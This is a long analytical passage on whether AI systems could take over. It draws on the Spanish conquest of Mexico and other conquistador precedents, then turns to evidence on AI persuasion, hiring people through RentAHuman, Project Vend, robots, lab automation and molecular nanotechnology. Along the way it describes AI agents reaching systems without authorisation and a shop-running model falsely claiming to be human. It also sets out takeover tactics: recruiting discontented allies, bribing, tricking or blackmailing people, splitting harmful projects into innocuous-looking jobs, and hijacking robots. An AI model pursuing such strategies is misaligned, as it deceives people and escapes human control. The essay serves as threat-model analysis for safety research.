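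In our world, erasing information produces heat. If Flint's random grid were a computer memory at room temperature, Landauer's principle implies that clearing it would take at least 2.9 × 10³⁹ joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 240,000 years. The agent would also need somewhere colder to send the heat. The Earth receives energy as concentrated sunlight and radiates waste heat into a dark sky. Cunningham observed that a self-replicating pattern in Critters would likewise need a source of food, although none of the replicators in Life needs one.

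### Deutsch's claim about knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that any physical transformation the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He considers people to be universal constructors, able in principle to bring about anything those laws allow. He argues that if a transformation broke no law but people could not achieve it however much they knew, that failure would be a testable regularity of nature, and therefore itself a law.

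The argument makes the claim hard to deny but limits what anyone can infer from it. Deutsch counts the time and resources available as part of the transformation, so stopping the car in time on bare ice is forbidden, while fitting chains first is achievable. Likewise, either some pattern can clear ash in Life or the rules forbid it, and the claim does not establish which. It also sets no limit on how long it might take to find the right knowledge.

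According to Deutsch, the open-ended growth of knowledge requires matter, energy and evidence. He argues that all three exist almost everywhere. His example is a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system. At roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, the cube holds about a billion tonnes of matter, enough for a space station and its crew. Fusing the hydrogen into heavier elements would supply building materials and energy. By a rough calculation, fusing all of it would release about as much energy as humanity now uses in a million years. Faint light from distant galaxies provides evidence, and waste heat would radiate into the cold surroundings.

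The claim is that an agent with the right knowledge can find enough matter and energy even in very unpromising places, not that knowledge can replace either. Collecting them can be very slow. A collector with an opening of one square kilometre, moving through the cube at 100 kilometres per second, would need about 190,000 years to gather a single gram of hydrogen. A larger collector would be quicker, but someone would have to bring the material for it from elsewhere.

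## The Spanish conquest of Mexico: a small force and its allies

A pattern in the Game of Life has to build or carry everything it uses, but people can get help from others who already have food, weapons and skills. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a famous example of how much such help can achieve. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, the Aztec empire had around five million people, according to the University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519*. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, fell a little over two years later. Some writers on AI take this as evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take over a large society.

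### From the landing to the siege

*Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016) puts Cortés's landing force at about 450 men, while Kendall Hunt's *The Conquest of Mexico* gives 550 soldiers, some 200 indigenous Cubans and 16 horses. Cortés left a third of his men on the coast and marched inland, against the orders of the governor of Cuba. He took about 200 porters and 40 or 50 warriors from the Totonacs, a coastal people who had allied with him.

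On 2 September Cortés reached Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small states that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and its army attacked him. In *Letter to King Charles I*, he wrote that he fought one of the battles that followed with half a dozen cannon, five or six muskets, forty archers and thirteen horsemen, and claimed that his men came out of it unhurt. But by the end of the fighting, over 45 Spaniards were dead, every surviving horse was wounded, and food was running out. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, a study of Tlaxcala's commander, concludes that the Spaniards would inevitably have lost if the fighting had gone on. Instead, Tlaxcala's rulers offered them an alliance.

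Cortés entered Tenochtitlan peacefully that November and seized its ruler, Moctezuma, within a week. The following April, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a second expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent to bring Cortés back. Cortés marched to the coast with 266 men and defeated the expedition, more by bribery and treachery than by fighting, and most of its men joined him. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was soon trapped with them. He broke out on the night of 30 June 1520, losing over 860 Spaniards and all his cannon.

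The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and defenders in canoes could attack anyone who advanced along its causeways, so Cortés had 13 sailing ships built. Labourers cut the timbers, porters carried them from Tlaxcala to the lake, and a long canal connected the building site with the water. Each ship was about 13 metres long and had 12 oarsmen and a small cannon. The ships protected the troops on the causeways and stopped canoes from bringing food and water into the city.

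Cortés counted his Spanish troops on 28 April 1521. Ríos Saloma (2021), in *El alarde cortesiano*, reports 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 men with swords and shields. They had 18 guns, compared with the 200 that King Ferdinand had assembled to besiege Málaga. The table combines Hassig's figures with Ríos Saloma's estimates for the siege of Tenochtitlan.

| Date | Spaniards | Indigenous allies with them |
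|---|---|---|
| August 1519, march inland | about 300 | 40–50 warriors, 200 porters |
| September 1519, end of the fighting in Tlaxcala | about 250 | fewer than 100 warriors, about 200 porters |
| June 1520, return to Tenochtitlan | about 1,300 | 2,000 additional Tlaxcalan warriors |
| July 1520, after the escape | fewer than 500 | unknown |
| May 1521, start of the siege | 950–1,050 | 50,000–90,000 |
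| June and July 1521 | about 1,000 | up to 150,000 |

By these figures, Spaniards made up 1 or 2 per cent of the besieging army at the start and less than 1 per cent at its peak. Hassig puts their share at 1 per cent at most. The city held out until 13 August, when the crew of one of the ships caught the city's last ruler, Cuauhtemoc, trying to escape by canoe.

### What Tlaxcala wanted from the Spaniards

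Hassig argues that the alliance was Tlaxcala's idea, although Cortés presented it as his own victory. Tlaxcala was slowly losing its war with the Aztecs. Both sides had similar weapons and tactics, so neither could easily break the other's line. Spanish guns and crossbows could break a line from a distance, as the Tlaxcalans had just experienced, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gap. Tlaxcala had enough soldiers to exploit it but lacked the weapons to create it.

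The Spaniards and their allies still needed each other at the end of the war. Aztec troops inside the city could defeat the allied armies when they fought without Spanish gunners, so the allies hid gunners in local dress among their own soldiers to lure the Aztecs into attacking. Since neither group was winning without the other, it makes little sense to ask what share of the victory belonged to the Spaniards, who made up 1 per cent of the force.

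The historian Matthew Restall argues that the Spaniards had even less control. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of Restall's 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall holds that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre of nobles at Cholula, a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. He sees the siege as a war between factions of the Nahua, the people to whom both the Aztecs and most Tlaxcalans belonged. Hassig agrees that indigenous leaders probably commanded whenever large armies fought. But he believes that Cortés ruled through the captive Moctezuma for months, whereas Restall argues that Moctezuma was never a prisoner and kept the Spaniards as curiosities near his zoo.

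The sources cannot fully settle this. The Spanish witnesses wanted rewards from their king, so they had reason to exaggerate their own part. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) explains that Tlaxcalan writers later left out the early battles and portrayed their people as loyal from the start because they wanted privileges under Spanish rule. But in both versions, Tlaxcala supplied most of what an army needs, including tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a safe base.

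### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo (2020) adds two cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor and later governed through puppet rulers. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo credits Albuquerque with completing his plan, although his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, leaving the Red Sea route open.

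Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that an AI with few resources could take over only if its technology made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. He argues that the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. The Spaniards' guns were slow to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

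He therefore thinks that strategic and diplomatic skill, gained from experience, made up the difference. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI might get the same benefit from greater intelligence, and would not need miraculous technology. In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A claimant defeats rivals one at a time, gains allies for the next fight with each victory, and becomes the ruler whom people expect others to accept.

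Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same history more briefly on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page "How smart could a superintelligence get?" cites the conquistadors to show that small advantages in science, technology and planning have repeatedly let one group of humans dominate another, even though the groups had much the same brains. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems would probably have far larger advantages, so even a strong lead in one or two respects might be decisive.

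Kokotajlo's diplomatic model fits Mexico well, but his comparison of sizes is misleading because it leaves out Cortés's allies. In the discussion after his talk, he says he would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, whereas they defeated empires about 10,000 times larger. By his own figures, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The armies were roughly similar in size, so the question is how Cortés came to be part of such a large one.

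The thought experiment also leaves out supplies and reinforcements by sea. If the 500 warriors had been Tlaxcalans, they would have had the support of Tlaxcala's whole army, but no ships would have brought them more gunpowder, horses or trained men, so they might have lacked more than skill.

### What the invaders found and what they brought about

Hostility towards the Aztecs existed before the Spaniards arrived. The empire taxed its subject cities but largely left them their own rulers, who could change sides and bring their warriors with them. Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, also had a disputed throne. When Cortés returned to the lake in December 1520, one of the claimants was already marching with him. The king fled, and the Spaniards gained a secure base. The Spaniards' own part was to recognise these divisions and make promises to the right people. Even this went badly at first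 in Tlaxcala, where they chased a small party of warriors into an ambush.

The Spaniards did not plan the smallpox epidemic either. Narváez's expedition brought the disease, which reached the Valley of Mexico in October 1520. According to Hassig, it killed around 40 per cent of the population of central Mexico within a year. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, was among the dead. The epidemic made it harder for the Aztecs to regain control of their subject cities before the siege, but it killed the Spaniards' allies too. It cannot explain the alliance with Tlaxcala, which was already a year old, or how the Spaniards survived their expulsion in the summer of 1520.

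After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped this limit after reading three long histories. Afonso's campaigns, which involved neither plague nor civil war, support dropping it, but it still seems right for Mexico and Peru.

Reinforcements depended on decisions as well as circumstances, such as the ships, men and gunpowder already in Spain's Caribbean colonies. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés was cut off from resupply and that all three conquests succeeded more or less without support from home. Hassig's account contradicts this for Mexico. Narváez's men made up most of the 1,300 Spaniards who entered Tenochtitlan in June 1520. Between their escape from the city and the siege, Cortés's Spanish force more than doubled because ships kept arriving on the coast.

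Cortés influenced how many reinforcements he got and when he could use them. He won over Narváez's men, and he probably delayed his return to the lake until ships could bring supplies after the hurricane season. He then kept his allies fighting through the summer, when they needed to tend their fields, because he knew the next hurricane season would cut off his gunpowder supply. Hassig believes the allies didn't know this. By the end, powder was so short that the Spaniards built a catapult, but it threw its stones straight up. Hassig thinks a few more weeks of fighting would almost certainly have turned the war against the Spaniards.

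The ships on the lake were the clearest product of Spanish planning, although they too needed local labour. Cortés also worked to hold the alliance together. His rules of war, which Ríos Saloma describes, forbade his soldiers to mistreat the allies or steal their plunder. *Cortés Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces his account of how the people of Xochimilco changed sides during the siege, and how he told them to be ready to attack in two days to test whether they were true allies. Such decisions helped him use an opportunity that he could not have created with a few hundred men.

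### Expeditions that failed

Conquests usually become famous because they succeed, so a list of famous conquests is weak evidence of how often such attempts work. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection, arguing that three such conquerors from one small region and period cannot be a coincidence, and that he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. But searching for similar stories adds more successes to the list without showing how many attempts failed.

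Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If he is right, the two successes in the Americas came from 8 to 14 attempts, or between one in seven and one in four. That would be a high success rate for such small forces, so the precedents still have some value as evidence, even though they were selected for success. He adds that the Americas had no other major empires for anyone to fail against. This supports the success rate but limits the claim to large states that already had cities, stored food and discontented subjects.

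Narváez's later attempt to settle Florida is a useful comparison. He left Spain in 1527 with about 600 people, and a hurricane destroyed two of his ships on the way. After landing in 1528, he sent the remaining ships along the coast and never saw them again. He marched inland with about 300 men, as many as Cortés had taken, and about three times as many horses as Cortés had.

Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, the expedition's treasurer, later described what happened. One local chief indicated that he was an enemy of the Apalachee, the people whose wealth the Spaniards hoped to find, and seemed to offer his help, but his people and the Spaniards soon fell out. When the Spaniards reached the Apalachee, they found maize but no gold, and took a chief hostage, as Cortés had done with Moctezuma. The Apalachee attacked the next day and kept attacking. Hungry and ill, the Spaniards ate their horses, built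 five boats and put to sea, where storms scattered them and Narváez disappeared. Cabeza de Vaca and three others, the landing party's only known survivors, reached Mexico City in 1536.

Narváez had seen Mexico and had similar weapons and a similar number of men, but he achieved nothing in Florida. The different surroundings may not fully explain his failure, since he also made serious mistakes, above all in parting with his ships. But Cortés's later career also suggests that whatever skill he had was not enough without the conditions he had found in Mexico. He led expeditions to Honduras and California with much more experience than he had in 1519, and Restall considers both evidence of incompetence.

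### How far partners can multiply a small force

At the siege, there were about 50 to 150 allied warriors for every Spaniard. Indirect action can therefore multiply a small force many times. It could do so quickly here because Tlaxcala had already trained and fed its army. But Tlaxcala had its own reason to fight, and it lacked something the newcomers could supply. The chief in Florida also had an enemy, but he could not offer an army on anything like this scale. When an AI system persuades or hires people, their motives and means matter too.

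Allies with their own motives can also leave. On 30 June 1521 the Aztecs routed one of the attacking columns. *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces the letter in which Cortés admitted losing 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies. Hassig counts 68 Spaniards captured. Many of the allies then went home, and Cortés could not punish them. He had hanged Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala's commander, for desertion shortly before the siege, but that was exceptional, and Tlaxcala's own rulers supported it.

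The Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards against the Aztecs, and for a while this worked. According to Oxford University Press, they expected the victors to rule as the Aztecs had, by taxing other cities and largely leaving them alone. Spain, however, was building an empire that it would control directly. Tlaxcala still kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, and its soldiers fought in further Spanish wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

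Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards off against one another and end up in control. He attributes this partly to Spanish cunning but leaves most of the question open. Supply from overseas was probably important, because new Spaniards kept arriving after 1521 while epidemics kept reducing the number of people the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours could draw on.

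## AI systems without bodies: acting through people and robots

An AI system starts with no body and no people to act for it. It runs on computers that people own, power and repair, and it can only produce text, images, sound and commands to other software. A common objection to fears about AI is therefore that software, however clever, cannot assemble a weapon or stop someone from unplugging it.

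Software cannot move anything by itself, but it can change the physical world if enough people or machines follow its instructions. Researchers have begun to test whether they will, so far in studies of persuasion, paid work, running a business and controlling robots.

### Replies to the objection

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could be a threat even if they were not superintelligent. He imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about a large number of AIs without bodies. Human-level skills would be enough, he argues, because the computers that train a system can afterwards run very many copies of it. He writes that "we've got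 a civilization-level problem" if the number of AIs is close to the human population.

The comparison overlooks the copies' dependence on data centres on Earth, which their opponents could switch off. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations. Karnofsky's argument therefore works best if the copies stay undetected or get their own computers before anyone tries to stop them.

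Yudkowsky and Soares describe ways an AI without a body could affect the world in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. An AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It can get people to help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or just by asking. It could take over robots, or companies might give it control of them.

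Their examples vary in strength. They mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, but those bosses had usually built their organisations while they were free. They also cite the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered them, when OpenAI switched it off. People can evidently become attached to a system that is not trying to recruit them, though complaining online took these users very little effort. Another example is a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They came because they expected to enjoy it, so the case is weak evidence of whether people would do something difficult or risky.

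Arguments about AI takeover often lose readers when they bring in speculative technology. The blogger José Luis Ricón tries to avoid it in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his site Nintil. He found that such arguments usually rely on advanced nanotechnology, a system that rapidly improves itself, or an ability to convince anyone of anything, and he excludes all three from his scenario. His imagined AI can manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist, and today's engineers would recognise its weapons. It has a perfect memory, plans better than people do, and can perform any human mental task about 100 times faster. Ricón assumes it has a hostile goal so that he can examine its power separately from its motives.

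He concludes that plenty of risk remains. He expects such a system to begin by sending requests over the internet, mostly to hack, bribe and impersonate people. Eventually it would need a way to give orders to humans, and it might build robots. But he thinks the danger depends on the system's surroundings. The same AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and might achieve little in seventeenth-century London. Today it could rent computers fairly anonymously and deal with people through screens, where it can pass as human. The odds in a conflict between AI and humanity can therefore change, and Nintil suggests that making society more resilient might be easier than giving AI systems the right goals.

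The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even more weight on an AI's surroundings. They distinguish its capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. For example, a system that can plan a factory has no power over one until someone gives it a budget and a manager who follows its instructions. Luuk makes a similar distinction between intelligence and control.

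The distinction is sound, but the limits may not hold. A capable system might use a little power to gain more, which is the question of acquisition again. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can measure how well current systems do in each channel.

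### Persuasion

The best evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 paid online participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is how much higher the participants' final ratings were than the control group's, adjusted for initial ratings.

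The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
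|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, so a few weak opponents do not explain the AI's lead. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

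The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. They made over 50 per cent more checkable factual claims than before, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in their own experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap narrowed but did not close.

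The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones.

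The AI seems to have won mainly because it had the means to deliver more information in the time available, not because it made better decisions about what words to use. It might lose much of this advantage in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second, but the experiments did not test that.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. Participants talked to one of them and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over several years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

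At that rate, an AI would need about 4,700 ten-minute conversations to raise an extra £1,000. These would take one person nearly 800 hours, but an AI could hold many of them at once. It would still have to find 4,700 people willing to listen. The people in the experiment were also giving away money they had only just received. The firm's earlier donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, so the experiment involved a much smaller sacrifice than real fundraising does.

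Most of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no measurable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to maintain their support, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

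The participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid to stay in it. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks on digital platforms may prevent an AI from reaching them. Breaking the law for a machine is also a much bigger step than agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence. The results suggest that Ricón did not overestimate AI when he assumed it would be as persuasive as a skilled con artist, but they do not support the assumption he rejected, that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

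### Hiring

An AI that cannot persuade people to help for free might pay them. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Through its software interface, a program can post a job, choose a worker and release the payment. Within two weeks, the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers. Its home page later advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not say how many jobs had been completed.

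The public listings give some idea of that number. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Of these, 37 were marked "completed", but only two of the 37 showed a worker, since a requester can close a job without hiring anybody. The true number could be higher, because another 39 jobs had been assigned and some people may have made arrangements outside the site. About a third of the listings came through the interfaces for software, although people can use those too.

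By 31 May the site had more listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 on RentAHuman and one rival site, of which 531 had been cancelled. Excluding promotional posts and similar listings, 779 advertised real tasks. Only 72 of those came from requesters labelled as agents or bots, and these requesters used 20 names in total. The labels are unverified, and the listings do not show who did the work or whether anyone was paid. Two rival sites were almost empty, and remained so in August.

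Reece Rogers, a journalist at *WIRED*, had no more success on the site and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered to work for as little as $5 an hour but received no offers. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was on his way, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived. Every job turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

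There are a few signs of completed work. ITC.ua's *Журналист два дня работал на ИИ с платформы RentAHuman*, a Russian-language account of the same test, links to a story about an American who earned $100 through the site, supposedly the first person paid by an AI. RentAHuman says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it is using the service in live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI, but it gives no figures for them.

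There is good evidence that AI agents can advertise physical jobs, but very little that this often gets the jobs done. Half of the listings in February had attracted at least 29 applications, so the site had enough workers. It mostly lacked requesters who had useful work and could see it through. An AI with money and a working account could still hire people without a special website, since couriers, freelancers and workshops already accept orders from strangers online.

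An AI can't easily get money or an account because banks and payment companies usually have to identify their customers, and an AI has no legal identity. It can act through a person or company that has one, or use cryptocurrency, which was the only payout method that worked when Rogers tried RentAHuman, according to ITC.ua. Acting through a person or company makes the AI dependent on someone who could close the account, and paying in cryptocurrency limits who will work for it.

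The AI also has to find out whether the work was done. RentAHuman holds the payment until the requester approves the worker's evidence. Requesters asked for a photograph in 37 per cent of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample and for proof of identity in 31 per cent. The figure for photographs rose to 57 per cent among listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, but that group is too small and uncertain for the difference to mean much.

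Suppose one worker in five fakes the evidence. If the AI sends a second worker to check, and the two don't know each other, both will deceive it in only one case in 25, but the cost roughly doubles. A second check also works only for results that the second worker can see. A visitor can confirm that a parcel has arrived, but not that a technician followed a procedure correctly the day before.

Workers, in turn, risk doing a job without being paid. One of the two researchers who studied the February listings applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. An employer that treats people like this will find it hard to get skilled or repeated help.

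People can also refuse a task, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see its description and not its purpose. In February, 300 of the 303 listings gave the requester's type as human, including every listing posted through the software interfaces, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. Refusal therefore limits obviously wrong jobs more than those that look ordinary. Splitting a harmful project into ordinary-looking jobs would hide its purpose from each worker, but it would also take more work to coordinate and check, and more people might notice something odd.

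### Running a shop

An AI that pays people regularly needs an income. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the AI, nicknamed Claudius, had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

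Claudius lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. It also once claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for tracking customers. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. Because the models and tools changed together, the result does not show how much each contributed. The Decoder notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained significant obstacles.

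The improvement is evidence that an AI can earn money from physical goods, at least on a small scale and with help. The Vend customers already knew about Claudius, and many treated it as a game. They managed to exploit it just for fun, and a competitor or a thief would have a stronger motive. Claudius also relied on others for its premises, deliveries and legal standing. Its profits would have been useless to it if the people running the project had stopped carrying out its orders.

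### Robots and laboratory equipment

Robots could do physical work without being persuaded or paid. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that today's robots are limited more by software than by hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines much more useful. In August 2025 Anthropic tested part of this idea with a four-legged robot and two teams of employees who were not robotics experts, only one of which could use Claude Opus 4.1. The team with Claude did more of the tasks and did them faster, but Claude could not complete them alone, getting stuck while trying to connect to the robot.

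Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test in *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human help. The model was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks the participants had completed. It was still poor at using the robot to move a ball, and Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from solving robotics.

Much of the work in these tests was programming, such as connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, and this is where a language model can save the most time. The model cannot make the robot walk faster than its motors allow. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes of programming and 10 minutes of walking. If the AI programs 20 times faster, the whole job takes 15 minutes instead of 110. Even if the programming took no time, the job would still take 10 minutes.

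Andon Labs' Butter-Bench, published in October 2025, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner to run household errands, such as bringing someone butter. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95. The robot did not have to grip or lift anything, so the models fell short on planning and understanding people, not on handling objects. These results predate Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

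Long jobs demand very high reliability. If a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, independently, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

To complete nine jobs out of ten, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.5 per cent of the steps. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again can do much better than this formula suggests, if the mistake is reversible. It can pick up a dropped towel in a few seconds, but it can't finish the job if it drops a glass and breaks it. People now often rescue robots from such failures, so an AI working without human help would need robots that can rescue and repair one another.

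It would also need access to the robots. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so permissions alone may not keep an AI away from networked machines. But a machine whose software the AI controls may still be unable to do the job the AI needs done. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can't replace a power cable, and its owner can pick it up and remove the battery. The AI would also be limited by the number of capable robots, which depends on how fast factories can build them.

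Laboratories may be an easier place to start than homes, because many of their instruments already take instructions from computers and work with standard containers in fixed positions. WAM's *Anthropic's new AI tool can conduct scientific experiments* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers a system that lets AI agents operate programmable equipment, including microscopes, lasers, robotic arms and liquid dispensers. The agents can change an experiment while it runs and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. In one case Claude examined living brain tissue and identified a particular structure in it. Anthropic is working on safeguards against errors before it releases the system more widely. People still have to supply the samples and materials. An AI can run more experiments in a week because it doesn't sleep, but it still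 has to wait for cell cultures to grow, which can take days.

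## Molecular machines: whether thought can replace experiment

An AI that could predict the results of cell culture experiments would not have to wait for the cultures to grow. Some writers expect a superintelligence to go much further, designing self-copying microscopic machines with little or no testing. Such an AI would need hardly any money, robots or allies at the start, because one working machine could make the rest from ordinary materials.

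### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines of this kind in a 1981 paper and made them famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler suggested that tiny mechanical arms could instead position reactive molecules precisely, so that they bond only where the designer wants. He expected this method, called molecular manufacturing, to produce very strong materials and more of the machines themselves. Such a machine, called an "assembler", would be a physical counterpart to the universal constructor that von Neumann designed for a grid world.

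The proposal depends on self-copying because a single arm is too slow. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, cites a Drexler design for an arm that would place about a million molecules a second. Placing one carbon atom at a time, the arm would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But Drexler calculated that a complete system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one device of about 70 million atoms could multiply into a gram of devices in 14 hours.

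Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom near it, and that there is no room for that many manipulators (the "fat fingers" problem). He also said that the atoms being moved would bond to the manipulator and would not release ("sticky fingers"). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules without them. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said that his factories would work without water and use machinery to position the molecules.

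*Grey goo is unlikely* mentions the complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it. The complaint seems fair for his "fat fingers" objection, but stickiness turned out to be a real difficulty for Drexler's followers too. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2006. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and it recommended funding experiments.

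### Yudkowsky's scenario and the experimental record

Yudkowsky made molecular machines part of the AI debate. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he described a plan that he considered a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do. The AI gets people to help make a first generation of protein-based machines, and nobody resists because the helpers do not know what they are making. These machines build much tougher ones, which Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria", and the tougher machines spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

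titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations as well as playing chess against engines, looked into the state of this technology in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The closest thing to a real programme was the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that formed in the early 2000s around Freitas and Ralph Merkle. It proposed a factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would build diamond-like products from simple gases such as propane. Even this factory would need electricity and cooling. The group planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

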